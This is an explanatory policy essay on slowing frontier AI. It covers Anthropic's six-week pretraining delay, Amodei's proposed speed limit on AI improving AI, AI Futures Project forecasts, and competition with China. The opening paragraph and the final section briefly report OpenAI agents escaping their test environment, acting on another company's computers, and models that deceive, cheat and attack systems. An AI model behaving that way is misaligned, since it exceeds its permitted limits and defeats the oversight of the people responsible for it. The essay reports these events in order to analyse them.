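OpenAI's August rules allowed staff up to 30 minutes to show that a serious alarm was false, and in that time the same agents would send almost 300 messages. In July the agents used the board for about five days. A faster switch is useful, but most of the possible improvement would come from noticing sooner. Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have already done on another company's computers.

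On September 29, during OpenAI's pause, President Trump announced an accord on "super intelligence" with six technology companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police. The reported commitments don't include a slowdown, though audits could help to verify one.

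### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

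*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei describes this wait as an experiment.

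Outsiders have trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is somewhat reassuring, but embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier schedule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the pause to cost the company much.

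### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the delay alongside an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require | Who would check or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public reports of serious incidents | The company makes the assessment |
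| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests of frontier models | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Access roughly equal to an employee's | Independent evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help improve its successors | A qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or use beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security | The government, which could block training or release |

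Dario Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".

The speed limit, the most original of the five, would have everyone wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. Noahpinion, an economics blog, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the pacing debate. Amodei points out that companies have used models for years to write data filters and to make calculations on chips more efficient. At the other extreme, he thinks no company should let each model build the next without any person understanding the process. He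 proposes a delay because a ban on all use of AI in AI research would be impractical.

To enforce this, an evaluator would need to know when the wait began, whether the new model was significantly more capable than its predecessor, and whether staff had used it to improve a successor too early. Company records could establish the date, but the other two questions require judgment. For example, a better data filter might make the next model both safer and more capable.

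Companies could also exploit the word "significantly." If the law defined it as a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company could improve its model four points at a time and never have to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed its wait.

If the index keeps rising at its recent rate of 14 points a year, researchers would be working with models roughly half a point behind the company's best under a 14-day wait and 3.5 points behind under a 90-day wait. Both gaps would double if the rate of progress doubled.

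### What the delays buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve. The median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or between one and two hours for each day the training run waits. The project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

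The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. During the six weeks, its staff can still look for better algorithms and improve existing models, so a run started in January may be better than one started in November. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period would apply to each new model and would interrupt the cycle in which better models speed up the research that produces even better ones.

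| Waiting period, if kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays in the table grow slowly, from roughly one full waiting period by the time AI research is automated to about two, or somewhat less, by the later milestone. The figures are medians of wide ranges. Those for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law with a loophole for small improvements would cause shorter delays.

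Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim and Lifland's estimate can both be true, since six weeks may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely postponing the danger. That is a poor trade unless Anthropic uses the time well or persuades others to follow.

### What the AI Futures Project would require

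The project's own proposals, which it published in August and calls tentative, would slow American companies much more. They are meant to run roughly in order, from the easiest to the most demanding:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
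- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies might have to spend at least 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research, which would leave 5 percent for everything else. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, and the government would adjust them according to how fast capabilities were rising.
- **A limit on the models that do AI research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At the recent rate, those would be about 10.5 points behind the best on Epoch's index.
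- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government would set a ceiling.

Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing either the minimum shares or the limit on research models, but not both. Under the minimum shares, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that improves capabilities. A company that used the 25 percent to build a better model would then reveal the method to its competitors.

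The risk ceiling is their ideal, but it is the hardest to get right. Their example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) per month. If a company stayed at that limit, the risk over a year would be

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 percent

which few people would accept if someone presented it as an annual figure. Nor can anyone yet measure such a risk to within a percentage point. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments would be subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

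They also believe that the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no law allows this, and that Congress moves too slowly to pass one in time. The government did stop Anthropic from offering two models in June, but it used export controls, which would not obviously cover models a company trains for its own use.

### Whether to pause

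Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed companies could build powerful AI safely.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It then wants to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

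Amodei and the project disagree mainly about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. The project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Neither side can prove its estimate. Someone unsure who is right has reason to want a slowdown that could last longer than two years if necessary. Amodei's plan would provide that only if its international step succeeded.

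Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes an argument that doesn't depend on settling the number of years. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development requires progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety depends on it. He thinks the case is especially strong for "building the brakes", so that people can stop if the evidence gets worse. He describes opponents who admit that humanity might someday survive only by slowing down as planning to die in that case.

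He is much less sure about how restraint would work in practice. He distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting progress, from "green-lighting", or having an institution approve further steps once they are safe. An international body that approved these steps might have to see each country's secret algorithms, and could concentrate control of AI in very few hands. A badly run slowdown could also provoke a backlash, or let unused improvements build up and then arrive all at once. These objections apply more to particular ways of slowing development than to slowing it at all, but any government that slows it has to choose a particular way.

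Companies have a reason to support a common rule while refusing to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company itself moves quickly, 60 percent if a competitor does, and 90 percent if they slow down together. Stopping alone would seem to lower the chance from 80 to 60 percent, so the company should ask for a joint slowdown and keep racing until it gets one, which is close to what Anthropic does. But every company can believe it is the careful one. If two rivals each give themselves 80 percent and the other 60, both will race, and at least one of them is mistaken.

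### Competition with China

Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That fits the experience with GPT-5, whose level two Chinese developers reached after about eight months. A slowdown would change the lead as follows:

new lead = old lead − American delay + Chinese delay

If the lead is nine months and American companies slow down by 18 months, the middle of Amodei's "year or two", they would stay ahead only if Chinese companies were also delayed by more than nine months. Anthropic's six weeks would fit easily within the lead, but the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk probably would not.

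If American progress slowed, Chinese progress would also slow somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, as Lifland and colleagues point out. Amodei wants to add to this delay by holding firm on export controls, and he backs three bills aimed at restraining China, according to Mowshowitz. But nobody has shown that these effects would add up to nine months, and restrictions meant to weaken China could make its government less willing to negotiate.

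The AI Futures Project's plan carries a different risk. If American companies paused for six months while diplomats talked and China continued at full speed, most of a nine-month lead would disappear. The project accepts that risk because it thinks a long international slowdown is the only way to make the danger from AI very small. The reasoning is consistent, but the plan depends on a US government that wants such a deal.

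The Trump administration has sent mixed signals. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even after progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Yet Amodei applauds the White House for encouraging further cooperation and for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow development in either country, though it might help each learn about the other's accidents. Carlsmith warns against treating present politics as fixed, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

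### What would count as slowing down

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026) that pacing lacks a workable definition. A participant in the debate that Mowshowitz collected had already admitted in August to having "no idea" how to measure a speed limit.

How much Anthropic's delay slowed development depends on the measure. The company slowed by six weeks if the measure is the date on which a training run starts. The AI Futures Project estimates a slowdown of 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic may not have slowed at all if the measure is the share of computing power that goes to customers and published safety research. Two governments that signed a promise to "pace" could each choose the measure that suited them and accuse the other of cheating.

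The objection is less serious for some proposals. An auditor can check whether 90 days have passed, or what share of a company's chips serves customers, without a general theory of speed. But the easiest things to check are only loosely connected to the danger. Amodei's thresholds with matching safety improvements are more closely connected to it, but this is one reason Lifland criticises them, since officials would have to make disputed judgments about risk using an immature science. His group prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research.

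Such a cap would have the same weakness as the treaty proposals, because better algorithms let a secret project do more with hidden chips. Carlsmith thinks this could limit how long countries that don't trust each other can sustain a slowdown. An American slowdown would be easier to verify, since evaluators could work inside the companies, read internal records and talk to staff.

### Using the time

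In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because companies would not have known what to do with it. Studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those failures directly, for example in July's transcripts.

The same reasoning counts against pausing very early and in favour of slowing down when models are close to dangerous, because those models are the most informative. It also makes timing mistakes more serious, since a developer that waits for the most informative model may already have built one it can't contain. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment before anyone at the company expected to need a pause.

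Anthropic has at least said who will use the time. If 100 people work on safety for six weeks and then return to their old jobs, they contribute about 12 years of one person's work, minus the time they spend learning a new subject. If they stay, the transfer could matter more than the delay. But Anthropic will also decide in January whether it has made enough progress, and by then its competitors will have had six more weeks to catch up.

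A waiting period could be more productive, because Amodei's wording would only stop a new model from improving the capabilities of later ones. Safety researchers could use the model from the first day. AI may end up doing most alignment research, and Carlsmith stresses that the amount of time it has would still matter. Under a 90-day rule, the people and models working on safety would have the company's best system for three months before the teams building its successor could use it. The evaluators would have to make sure that those teams were not relabeling their usual work to get around the rule.
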